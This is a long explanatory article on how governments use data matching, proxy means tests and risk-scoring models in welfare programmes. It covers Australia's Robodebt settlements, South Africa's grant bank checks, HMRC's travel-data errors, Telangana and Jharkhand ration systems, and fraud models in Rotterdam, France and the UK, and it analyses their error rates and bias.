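The Federal Court approved the first settlement, worth A$112 million, on 11 June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money was for interest, and the government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts. People who had received a demand but paid nothing got none of the money.

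The royal commission then published thousands of documents, including many that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Some of them supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. Two members of the original class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The government settled again after mediation in July 2025, so no trial tested what individual officials had known.

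This second settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first. It provides A$475 million in compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. People whose money the government wrongly took may choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Some others may claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone who says they lost more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them, because many documented deaths were connected to Robodebt demands.

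The settlement's categories show that some of these people did owe money. In some cases officials had recalculated an averaged debt by another method and found that the person owed at least as much as the government had taken. Other people had supplied income details in reply to the letter, and officials had calculated their debts from those details. This last group gets nothing, because their debts were not based on averaging. A gap between two records can be a good reason to ask a person about their income, but the unlawful debts arose when the department treated the average as what the person had actually earned.

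About 125,000 people registered for compensation. The government planned to exempt their payments from tax and income tests (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and Parliament passed the necessary bill in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. The company that helped finance the appeal is still disputing its A$35 million share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

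The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of its report. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme.

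The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred no one for criminal charges. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result and said it supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Even if it was, its age gave it no better basis in the statute, and the scheme applied it to far more people than any office could have checked by hand.

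### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

In Australia the proxy conflicted with the statute, but South Africa's government wrote a proxy into its regulations. In May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. The grant started at R350 a month and rose to R370 (about US$23) in April 2024. Only people with "insufficient means" qualify, which the rules define as not receiving income or financial support. The limit has been R624 a month since August 2022.

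The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) cannot observe what 15 million people live on. The regulations therefore allowed a "proxy means test", which the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes. People had to apply online, and the test included their own declaration and answers to a questionnaire. SASSA also searched other government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of support, and asked banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. If the deposits came to more than R624, SASSA refused the grant, whatever the money was for. When the bank and the databases disagreed, SASSA used the bank's answer.

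*Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives two examples of deposits that are not income: a temporary loan and money received on behalf of someone else. Although the title mentions AI, comparing deposits with R624 is a fixed rule that needs no machine learning.

Suppose a man with no work shares his bank account with his sister, who has none of her own. Her employer pays R2,000 into it, and she withdraws the money the same day. The bank check treats him as having R2,000 to live on. The check can also count the same money twice when it moves within a household. If a woman earns R700 and sends R650 to her unemployed husband, both accounts receive more than R624, although they have only R700 between them.

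Robodebt counted real earnings but assigned them to the wrong fortnights. SASSA checked the right month but could not separate income from other money. These errors are also likely to affect different people. A casual worker paid in cash may pass SASSA's check because the money never reaches a bank, while someone who depends on small loans from relatives may fail it.

The databases were also unreliable, because people stayed on them after leaving a job or a course. The court's judgment cites a 2021 estimate by a South African research unit that such records, often more than a year old, led the agency to reject about 35 percent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The applicants in the court case relied on this estimate, which predates the current rules.

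A wrongly rejected applicant could appeal within 90 days, but the regulations barred any evidence that they had not given with the original application, and the online application form had nowhere to upload such evidence. So someone whose account had held her sister's wages could not submit her sister's payslip.

New rules in April 2022 made the bank check decisive and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Within a month, applications fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The lower limit alone would have excluded many people, so the bank check cannot account for the whole drop. A lawsuit by Black Sash, a human rights organisation, then led the government to raise the limit to R624.

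### The High Court's ruling and the appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. The National Treasury, which led the defence, argued that a scheme on this scale needed protection against fraud, and that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably as a bank check. Without one, it said, the state would end up paying everybody. It also estimated that leaving loans, gifts and similar payments out of "income" could cost up to R60 billion more a year, when the grant's whole budget was R33.6 billion.

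At R370 a month, R60 billion would pay for about 13.5 million more people. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, and it was already paying about 8 million of them. That leaves about 10 million, so the Treasury's upper figure looks too high. But even if the figure were much lower, the meaning of one word would determine whether millions of people received the grant.

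Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He defined income as money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular payments that the recipient has a legal right to. He ruled that the bank check, the database check, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unconstitutional. The government had already conceded that its appeals were too narrow. Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards, but concluded that officials had kept using the two checks to reduce the number of people they had to pay. He noted that SASSA itself had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports.

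He did not object to the agency asking on the application form how people supported themselves and how much money they had received, including gifts. The agency could still ask about a deposit, but it could no longer assume it was income.

His definitions are hard to apply in practice because they depend on why the money arrived and whether the recipient had a right to it, and a bank record often shows neither. Under them, a man whose cousin sends him R5,000 every month as a kindness would count as having no income and no financial support, because the cousin has no duty to pay. Some taxpayers would find that odd, and the Treasury had warned that ignoring large gifts would lead to outcomes that made no sense.

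Twala allowed the government to appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that SASSA was still checking people's accounts every month. SASSA's lawyer conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury now estimated that the applicants' demands, which included a larger grant and a higher income limit, would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

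The applicants answered that if the government wants to pay fewer people, it should openly tighten the eligibility criteria. According to GroundUp, their lawyer also said they wanted only modest increases, closer to inflation. He estimated that the R20 rise in 2024 would have cost about R2 billion, less than 1 percent of the social assistance budget at the time.

Damons (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, that the court had not yet given its judgment. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The government has postponed the permanent income support policy that would replace the grant, because officials may have to redesign the policy if they lose the case.

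## Treating matched records as the truth about a person

Robodebt relied on tax records, and South Africa's grant agency relied on bank records. Other organisations had collected both sets of records for their own purposes. Data matching usually works this way, and the agency has to decide whether a record belongs to the claimant and what it shows about them.

### How a match becomes a decision

The agency first chooses an identifier, a detail that lets it recognise the same person in two sets of records. A tax or social security number works well if both sets contain it. Otherwise the agency has to combine weaker details, such as name, date of birth and address.

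It then links the records. Exact matching joins two records only if the chosen details are identical, so "Mohammed Khan" in one file will not match "Mohd Khan" in another. Amnesty International (2024) describes how other software links records that are only similar. The software cleans the data and groups records that might refer to the same person, so it doesn't have to compare every possible pair. Within each group, it scores how similar each pair is, often using a model that has learned from data. Finally, it clusters the pairs that score above a threshold and treats each cluster as one person.

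Somebody has to choose that threshold. The software will join records of different people if it is too low and miss records of the same person if it is too high. Even a tiny error rate per comparison can add up to a large risk for one person. Suppose the software compares a poor woman with 5,000 car owners who have similar names, and wrongly accepts one pair in 100,000. She then has about a 5 percent chance of being wrongly matched to a car owner. If the software checks ten registers with the same risk in each, and a match in any of them disqualifies her, her chance of being wrongly disqualified is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

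Next, the agency infers a fact from a match or a gap in the records. It may conclude that a family is not poor because they have a registered car, or that someone has emigrated because there is no record of a flight home. It then writes to the person or stops their payments.

This process can fail in three ways. The agency may link a claimant to somebody else's record. It may have no record of something the claimant did. Or it may have an accurate record of the right person and draw the wrong conclusion from it, as Centrelink did with annual earnings. Better matching software can reduce wrong links, but it cannot supply details of a journey that nobody recorded or show why somebody made a payment.

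### Child benefit and the missing flight home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. If the family emigrates without telling anyone, the payments can continue for years.

*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families. HMRC sent claimants' names, national insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

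The Home Office advised HMRC that the passenger data could not establish residence on their own. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The data also showed no return journey for people who flew out and came back by ferry, or for people from Northern Ireland who flew home through the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK. This cleared 527 of 4,183 people. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 61 percent of them ineligible. HMRC could not get experienced staff in time for the full rollout in August 2025, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The period searched also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC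 noticed only after the rollout had begun.

By October HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants, and it stopped each person's payments when it wrote to ask for proof of residence. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Sharna Vincent's family missed a trip to Portugal booked for October 2023 because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter reached her two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. The evidence HMRC wanted included tickets for the return journey, which a family that had not travelled could hardly provide. Most claimants probably received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

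By April 2026 HMRC had found 9,010 of the claimants (38 percent) ineligible. It had confirmed another 14,156 (59 percent) as eligible or cleared them through payroll records, and the rest were still open. The true error rate may be somewhat lower than 59 percent, because HMRC had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports a higher figure for the end of December, when 17,048 people, or 72 percent, had their payments back. By then HMRC had completed only a tenth of the cases it eventually ruled ineligible, so some of those people presumably lost their payments again.

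HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff decided to suspend each payment, so by its account these decisions were not automated. But the staff were following a procedure under which a gap in the travel data was enough to stop the money, so their involvement did little to protect eligible families.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, apologised, and used a simpler payroll check to restore 5,327 payments automatically. By the following April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It restarted the programme in March 2026. The programme now uses ferry and rail data, starts with a payroll check, and gives claimants a month to reply before HMRC stops any payment.

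### The rickshaw puller's car

The clearest example of a wrong link comes from the southern Indian state of Telangana. Poor families with a ration card can buy rice at a fraction of the market price, but families that own a four-wheeled vehicle are ineligible for the card. Officials used to visit applicants and inspect their papers. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, which searches up to 30 government databases and combines the results into a profile of each resident. It uses machine learning to link the records, then marks a family as ineligible if a close enough match indicates that the family breaks one of the programme's rules. Officials had to consult the system and could override its result only if they gave reasons and evidence.

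Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, reports that the state rejected her renewal in 2021 because software had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A charity helped her find the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake, then refused her again on the false ground that her family earned too much.

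Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. That period began before the state adopted Samagra Vedika, and nobody has shown how many of the cancellations the software caused. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* gives a total of 2.1 million and reports that the state considered 17 criteria.

The state had cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. After hearing a challenge to the cancellation, the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered officials to check all of the cancelled cards in the field. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a check and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471 (7.5 percent).

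The government had previously said that the system assigned a house or vehicle to the wrong person less than 5 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, and the field checks don't reliably show the overall error rate either. Families who knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply, which would push the approval rate up. But Bee's case shows that officials could still refuse someone after admitting the original mistake. Even so, the result means at least 15,471 of these families should have had a card when the state checked them.

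In the Pulitzer Center investigation, Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defended the system. He said that visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that departments had tested the system and found it very accurate. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, an official said that the system's "efficiency rate" had improved from 84 percent and that staff personally checked cases where it had overlooked a genuine applicant.

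Outsiders cannot test these claims. The state refused to release the source code because the company that built the system had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year planning to run invented records through the company's general matching product, but could not afford access.

### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

In Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, researchers compared areas with and without a new identity check. The state government sends grain to local dealers, who sell it cheaply to people with ration cards. Some of the grain never reaches them, and economists call the missing share leakage. To reduce leakage, the state began requiring buyers to give a fingerprint, which a machine compared with the record linked to their Aadhaar number, India's 12-digit national identifier.

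Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a randomised experiment in 132 blocks, which are subdivisions of a district. They randomly assigned 87 blocks to introduce the check early, and the others served as a comparison until they adopted it in May 2017. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups could be attributed to the check.

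The fingerprint check by itself did not reduce leakage, but it made the food harder to collect and shut out some entitled people, especially the most vulnerable. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply by Drèze and other economists who had surveyed 890 households in the state, points to a likely reason. About 20 percent of the grain was leaking in the comparison areas, but at most 3 percent of the cards were fake. Much of the loss came from dealers giving real customers less than their full ration, which a fingerprint check cannot prevent.

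In July 2017 the state began using the machines' sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery. Many dealers no longer had the grain. Deliveries in the early areas fell by about 38 percent, and roughly half the reduction came out of people's rations. In the first month an extra 1.6 million people received nothing. After four months of complaints, the state suspended the policy for almost a year.

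Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze objects that the fall came from this second reform, which every area adopted at once, so the evidence for it is not experimental. He also argues that the state had mostly recovered grain that dealers had diverted earlier, and that the effect had largely faded within three months. Muralidharan and colleagues replied that starting afresh, without charging dealers for old stocks, might have reduced leakage without hurting cardholders, but nobody tested this. Both sides accept that the fingerprint check alone imposed burdens without reducing leakage.

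The state also cancelled hundreds of thousands of ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached, and called them fake. The cards did lack a number, but the researchers' household survey found that most of the holders were real people, so the state had drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. It did not tell the families about the cancellations. One of these families was that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who, Drèze writes, died after prolonged hunger that September.

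He also gives the example of a widow whose worn fingertips the machine cannot read. Her dealer knows her and used to give her the rice anyway, at no cost to himself. Once the state deducts unrecorded sales from his stock, he has to pay for her rice himself. Other dealers had used the same freedom to steal, so a rule that limited theft also penalised a dealer for acting on local knowledge.

### Why the errors fall on poor people

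Someone with a regular job has a new payroll record every month, and HMRC could use these records to clear thousands of claimants without asking them anything. Its payroll system does not cover the self-employed. In a country where most poor people work informally, few will have such a record to correct a bad match.

An address is less useful for identifying someone when many people live there. Bee shares three rooms with 12 relatives, so a matching address would not show which member of the household a record belongs to. Names are also unreliable, because clerks in Telangana record them in several languages and dialects. Software will miss real matches if it requires identical spellings, but allowing variations will sometimes link the records of two different people.

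The searches are also one-sided, because agencies look up people who claim support and search for facts that would disqualify them. A poor family falsely linked to a car can lose its rice, a risk that a wealthy family that never applies doesn't face.

The Jharkhand survey is direct evidence of the pattern, since the cards without Aadhaar numbers tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste households. The British case is weaker evidence about poverty, because many families who receive child benefit are not poor.

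### Asking before stopping the money

Agencies have good reasons to match records. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending, mostly because people had not reported a change in their circumstances. Regularly asking every family to confirm its circumstances would bother millions of people to find the few with unreported changes. Even the badly run rollout identified 9,010 ineligible claimants, and HMRC expects it to save £60 million.

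HMRC could have asked them first at little cost. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for one child, four more weeks of payments to all 9,010 would have cost about £975,000, or £1.6 million if each had two children. It could then have tried to reclaim the money.

Home visits cost more than letters, and Telangana had processed less than half of its applications three months after the court's order. But the visits came years after many families had lost their food. *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges faulted the state for cancelling before it verified. In Jharkhand, a visit would have shown officials that most of the supposedly fake households existed, as the researchers' survey did.

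India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told parliament that it advises states to verify cases properly, including in the field. It leaves cancellations to the states and has no figures on how many cards they have cancelled through electronic identity checks.

Asking first does not protect someone who never sees the letter or cannot answer it. Under HMRC's new procedure, a claimant who does not reply within a month loses the payments, and after a second month without a reply HMRC ends the claim. When the procedure began, staff also telephoned and texted people to offer help, but they were opening only 50 to 100 cases a week.

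## Scoring claimants for the risk of fraud or error

HMRC chose to question parents whose flight home was missing from a record. Other agencies use a risk score to choose people whose files resemble those of past claimants with wrong payments. If agencies checked claims at random, staff would spend most of their time on correct ones, so it is reasonable to look first where mistakes are more likely. But a model can estimate where mistakes are likely only from the cases it was trained on.

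### From old investigations to a score

To train the model, analysts label each past investigation "yes" if the investigator found fraud or error and "no" otherwise. The inputs are details the agency had on file, such as age, income and type of benefit. The model then gives each claimant a score, often between 0 and 1. Officials may investigate claimants from the highest score down until they run out of staff, instead of setting a threshold.

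France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, scores claimants using logistic regression, a fairly simple method in which each trait multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed amount. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies, lists multipliers from the version Cnaf introduced in January 2026. In one of that version's two formulas, having a partner without a job multiplies the odds by 1.3, receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits by 2.9, and receiving a wage supplement of more than €250 a month by 2.6.

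Suppose a household without these traits has a 10 percent risk, or odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11. A household with all three has odds of 0.11 × 1.3 × 2.9 × 2.6 = 1.09, or a risk of about 52 percent, even though none of the traits is itself a mistake or fraud.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claimants and pays 2 percent of them, or 2,000 people, the wrong amount. Its model correctly flags 70 percent of these, or 1,400 people. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 98,000, or 9,800 people. The agency now has 11,200 people to investigate, of whom only 1,400, or 12.5 percent, were paid the wrong amount.

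The model is still useful to the agency, because investigators who picked people at random would find an incorrect payment only 2 percent of the time. A manager can truthfully report a sixfold improvement even though seven out of eight people the model selected were receiving the right amount.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common wrong payments are. If 21 percent of the claimants were wrongly paid, the same model would flag 14,700 people correctly and 7,900 wrongly, so 65 percent of the flags would be right. The agency could also raise the threshold for flagging a claimant. If the model then caught 40 percent of the original 2,000 wrongly paid claimants and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest, 29 percent of the flags would be right, but the agency would miss 1,200 wrong payments instead of 600.

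Even a correct flag does not show that the claimant was dishonest. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a report by a British parliamentary committee, puts overpayments caused by officials' mistakes at £1.0 billion in 2024–25. Such mistakes also led to £1.2 billion in underpayments, which a model trained to find overpayments is not designed to detect. Cnaf's model is meant to identify households that Cnaf has overpaid by more than €600 over six months, although Cnaf points out that a check can also end with the claimant receiving money.

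### Learning from earlier suspicion

Labels exist only for people whom somebody chose to investigate. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which has about 30,000 welfare recipients, used a risk model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how journalists obtained the model and its code from the city, which also accidentally disclosed the training data.

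The city had selected some of the people in the training data at random and investigated others after anonymous tips or in sweeps of a whole group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Investigators had found some "illegality" in about half of the training cases, compared with about 21 percent of a random sample.

This kind of model learns from the proportion of "yes" labels, so investigating a group more often does not by itself teach it that the group is risky. But investigating different groups in different ways can bias it. Suppose men and women are equally likely to be overpaid. The office investigates 1,000 women after tips, which are often right, and finds overpayments in 500 cases. It investigates 1,000 men in a sweep and finds overpayments in 200. A model trained on all 2,000 cases will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, although the only difference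 was how the office chose whom to investigate. The office then investigates more women, and some of those cases become labels for the next version of the model.

Rotterdam retrained its model every year. Braun and colleagues thought it very likely that the selection methods had skewed the data, but they could not tell which groups this had affected, because the city withheld the labels. O'Sullivan (2026) argues more broadly in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that models trained on past enforcement repeat its biases, and cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

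Labels from a random sample would avoid this problem, but they are expensive to collect. If 2 percent of claimants are wrongly paid, 1,000 random investigations will find only about 20 examples of wrong payment to learn from.

The Rotterdam data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

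Some of the model's 315 inputs came from caseworkers' own assessments, including comments on people's appearance and attitude. A colleague can learn from a comment such as "withdrawn today, her mother died last week", but a model of this type needs a number or a category. If the field records only that a comment exists, praise and criticism look the same. In Rotterdam, people with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment under headings such as attitude, and the missing comments slightly raised their scores. A caseworker who saw the empty field might guess that the claimant and the previous caseworker had no language in common.

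The field for a claimant's language had a similar problem. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

### What the Rotterdam tests found

Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine checks on the data in their file, and each new tree is built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The city ranked every recipient by the resulting score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

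To measure the effect of a single trait, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data that differed only in that trait. For example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, then ran both through the model. They counted the top 10 percent of scores as high-risk. Records marked female were 1.25 times as likely to be in that group as the same records marked male, and records marked as having poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as those marked as having good Dutch.

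The researchers also compared people as they appeared in the data and found that parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When they gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tended to share. Several traits together had much larger effects. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's.

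These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher-scoring groups had more wrong payments, because the researchers did not know the results of the investigations. Some of the altered files may also describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler.

The city found in its own evaluation that the model was only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If accuracy here means the share of flags that were correct, and 21 percent of random flags were correct, then about 32 percent of the model's flags were correct.

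Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said that its own tests had found similar bias, that changing the inputs four times had not removed the bias, and that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It also defended the purpose of the checks, saying that people fare worse the longer a change in their circumstances goes unnoticed.

According to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the city had paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, say it ended for good in 2023. They argue that anyone who had examined the model's categories and their history could have seen these biases before the city used it. That is plausible for the language inputs, but the effect of an empty comment field would have been hard to predict without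 running the model.

### France's family benefits score

Cnaf calculates a score for more than 13 million households every month. In October 2025 its statisticians compared the households with the highest scores to all households registered with it. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* gives their figures for the 2018 model Cnaf was then using.

| Households | Share of all households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of score-based inspections, 2024 |
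|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of its ethics committee, reports that 31 percent of single parents had a long-running overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households. Single parents accounted for 27 percent of the large, long-running overpayments but almost half of the inspections.

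Much of this gap comes from inspecting only the top of the list, where even a moderate difference in average risk has a large effect. The working group estimated that single parents would make up about half of the households inspected if Cnaf inspected 1 percent of all households, and 40 to 43 percent if it inspected 5 percent. A single mother who has declared everything correctly is therefore much more likely to be inspected than a childless couple who have done the same. According to the claimants' brief, the extra errors come from the complexity of the rules for the poorest households, and the state should not use this complexity to justify inspecting them more.

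Cnaf introduced its new model in January 2026 and published the code. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the model does not use nationality, gender, address or records of how people use their online accounts. It does use income and benefits received, which Cnaf considers unavoidable. Cnaf says the score selects less than 1 percent of its checks. But most of those checks are automatic comparisons of data, and the score selected 6.5 percent of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out in 2024.

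Leaving out nationality did not remove the disparity, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. La Quadrature du Net reports that foreign nationals are still overrepresented among the highest scores. Single parents make up 40 percent of the highest-scoring 5 percent in the part of the new model that covers periods since March 2025, when Cnaf began pre-filling people's income on two benefit forms. Pre-filling prevents some errors, and Cnaf expects it to make many checks unnecessary.

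In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring, and ten more had joined them by January 2026. A year into the case, the national ombudsperson concluded that Cnaf had not shown that it needed to inspect protected groups more often. Cnaf told the court that the study by its own statisticians was not reliable, and that its targeting was bound to affect poorer households more. The organisations replied that the study had covered every household on Cnaf's books in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that written arguments were due to close at the end of January and that a public hearing was expected that spring.

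### Sweden's privacy investigation

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency also used an AI system to profile claimants by risk, and the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection investigated it. *The Opacity of Seeing* (Eneman, Källström and Ljungberg, 2026) analyses the formal letters the two authorities exchanged. It concludes that technical, legal and institutional conditions together make it harder to see how the agency produces a risk score, even as the agency becomes able to examine more of claimants' lives. The letters are evidence of how officials justify and supervise such a system. Testing whether it selects some groups unfairly would require comparing the scores with the results of investigations into claimants.

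### Britain's advances model and the new test

A new Universal Credit claimant can ask for an advance, a repayable payment to cover the wait for the first regular one. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to assess these requests. An employee reviews the highest-risk requests and approves or refuses them.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that employees refused about 7,000 requests for Universal Credit advances flagged by the algorithm over three years, saving less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Fraud in advances has fallen by much more than the amount saved by these refusals, but DWP attributes most of the fall to its other controls.

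DWP's fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer foreign nationals than British ones. Once referred, both groups were equally likely to be refused. This suggests that the model did not refer foreign nationals on weaker grounds, provided that employees judged both groups fairly. If employees shared the model's bias or deferred to it, refusal rates could be equal even though the model was biased.

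The result for age is harder to defend, because the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over and those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP had enough data to test fully. A spokesperson told Trendall that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always made the final decision. If that means three times better than choosing at random, and 3 percent of requests were fraudulent, 91 percent of the flags would still be wrong.

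DWP sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, and the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) appeared among the Public Accounts Committee's papers in September.

A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. According to Beyond the Vote, DWP has carried out 1.15 million of these reviews since August 2022 and saved £581 million, or about £505 per review. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that DWP told MPs at an earlier hearing that AI for these reviews would learn from past cases, and admitted that the AI was biased. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a model to choose which claims to review, with staff still making every decision.

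A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures. The statement can be true of both models, since each sends cases to an employee for a check, and a fraud investigation would be a later step. But the figures the MP requested would show how often people are checked for no good reason, and which people they are.

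### When a review amounts to a decision

In principle, selecting someone for review doesn't change their entitlement. An official looks at the facts and may find nothing wrong. If payments continue during the review and the questions are easy to answer, a wrongly selected claimant loses perhaps an afternoon of their time.

Cnaf relied on this distinction in court and argued that an inspection only requires people to answer the inspector's requests. The ombudsperson disagreed, because an inspection intrudes on people's private lives and puts them under suspicion. The claimants added in their brief that inspectors can visit the home, ask to see any document there and question the neighbours.

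The distinction also depends on how freely staff can depart from the ranking. Cnaf's inspectors were not simply following the score, since 37 percent of the households with scores of 0.9 or more were not inspected within a year. But their lists put the highest scores first, and they inspected nearly everyone in the top 1 percent. The ethics working group warned that a court might treat the score as an automated decision if the score effectively determined what happened next.

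An inspector may also assume from the start that a high-scoring household has done something wrong. The sociologist Vincent Dubois found this in a study commissioned by Cnaf and quoted by La Quadrature du Net. One employee told him that colleagues felt there must be something to find if they had been sent to a household. An inspector who searches long enough through two years of complicated declarations may well find a mistake, which then becomes a "yes" in the training data for the next model.

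Whether an agency withholds money before or after a review matters most to people who need it immediately. A flagged applicant for a Universal Credit advance gets nothing until an employee has reviewed the request, so even a review that ends in approval delays the money. In the example with 100,000 claimants, an agency that keeps paying during its reviews sends 9,800 unnecessary letters, while one that stops payments first, as HMRC did with child benefit, withholds money from 9,800 people who are entitled to it.

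## Turning a computer's finding into a debt or a penalty

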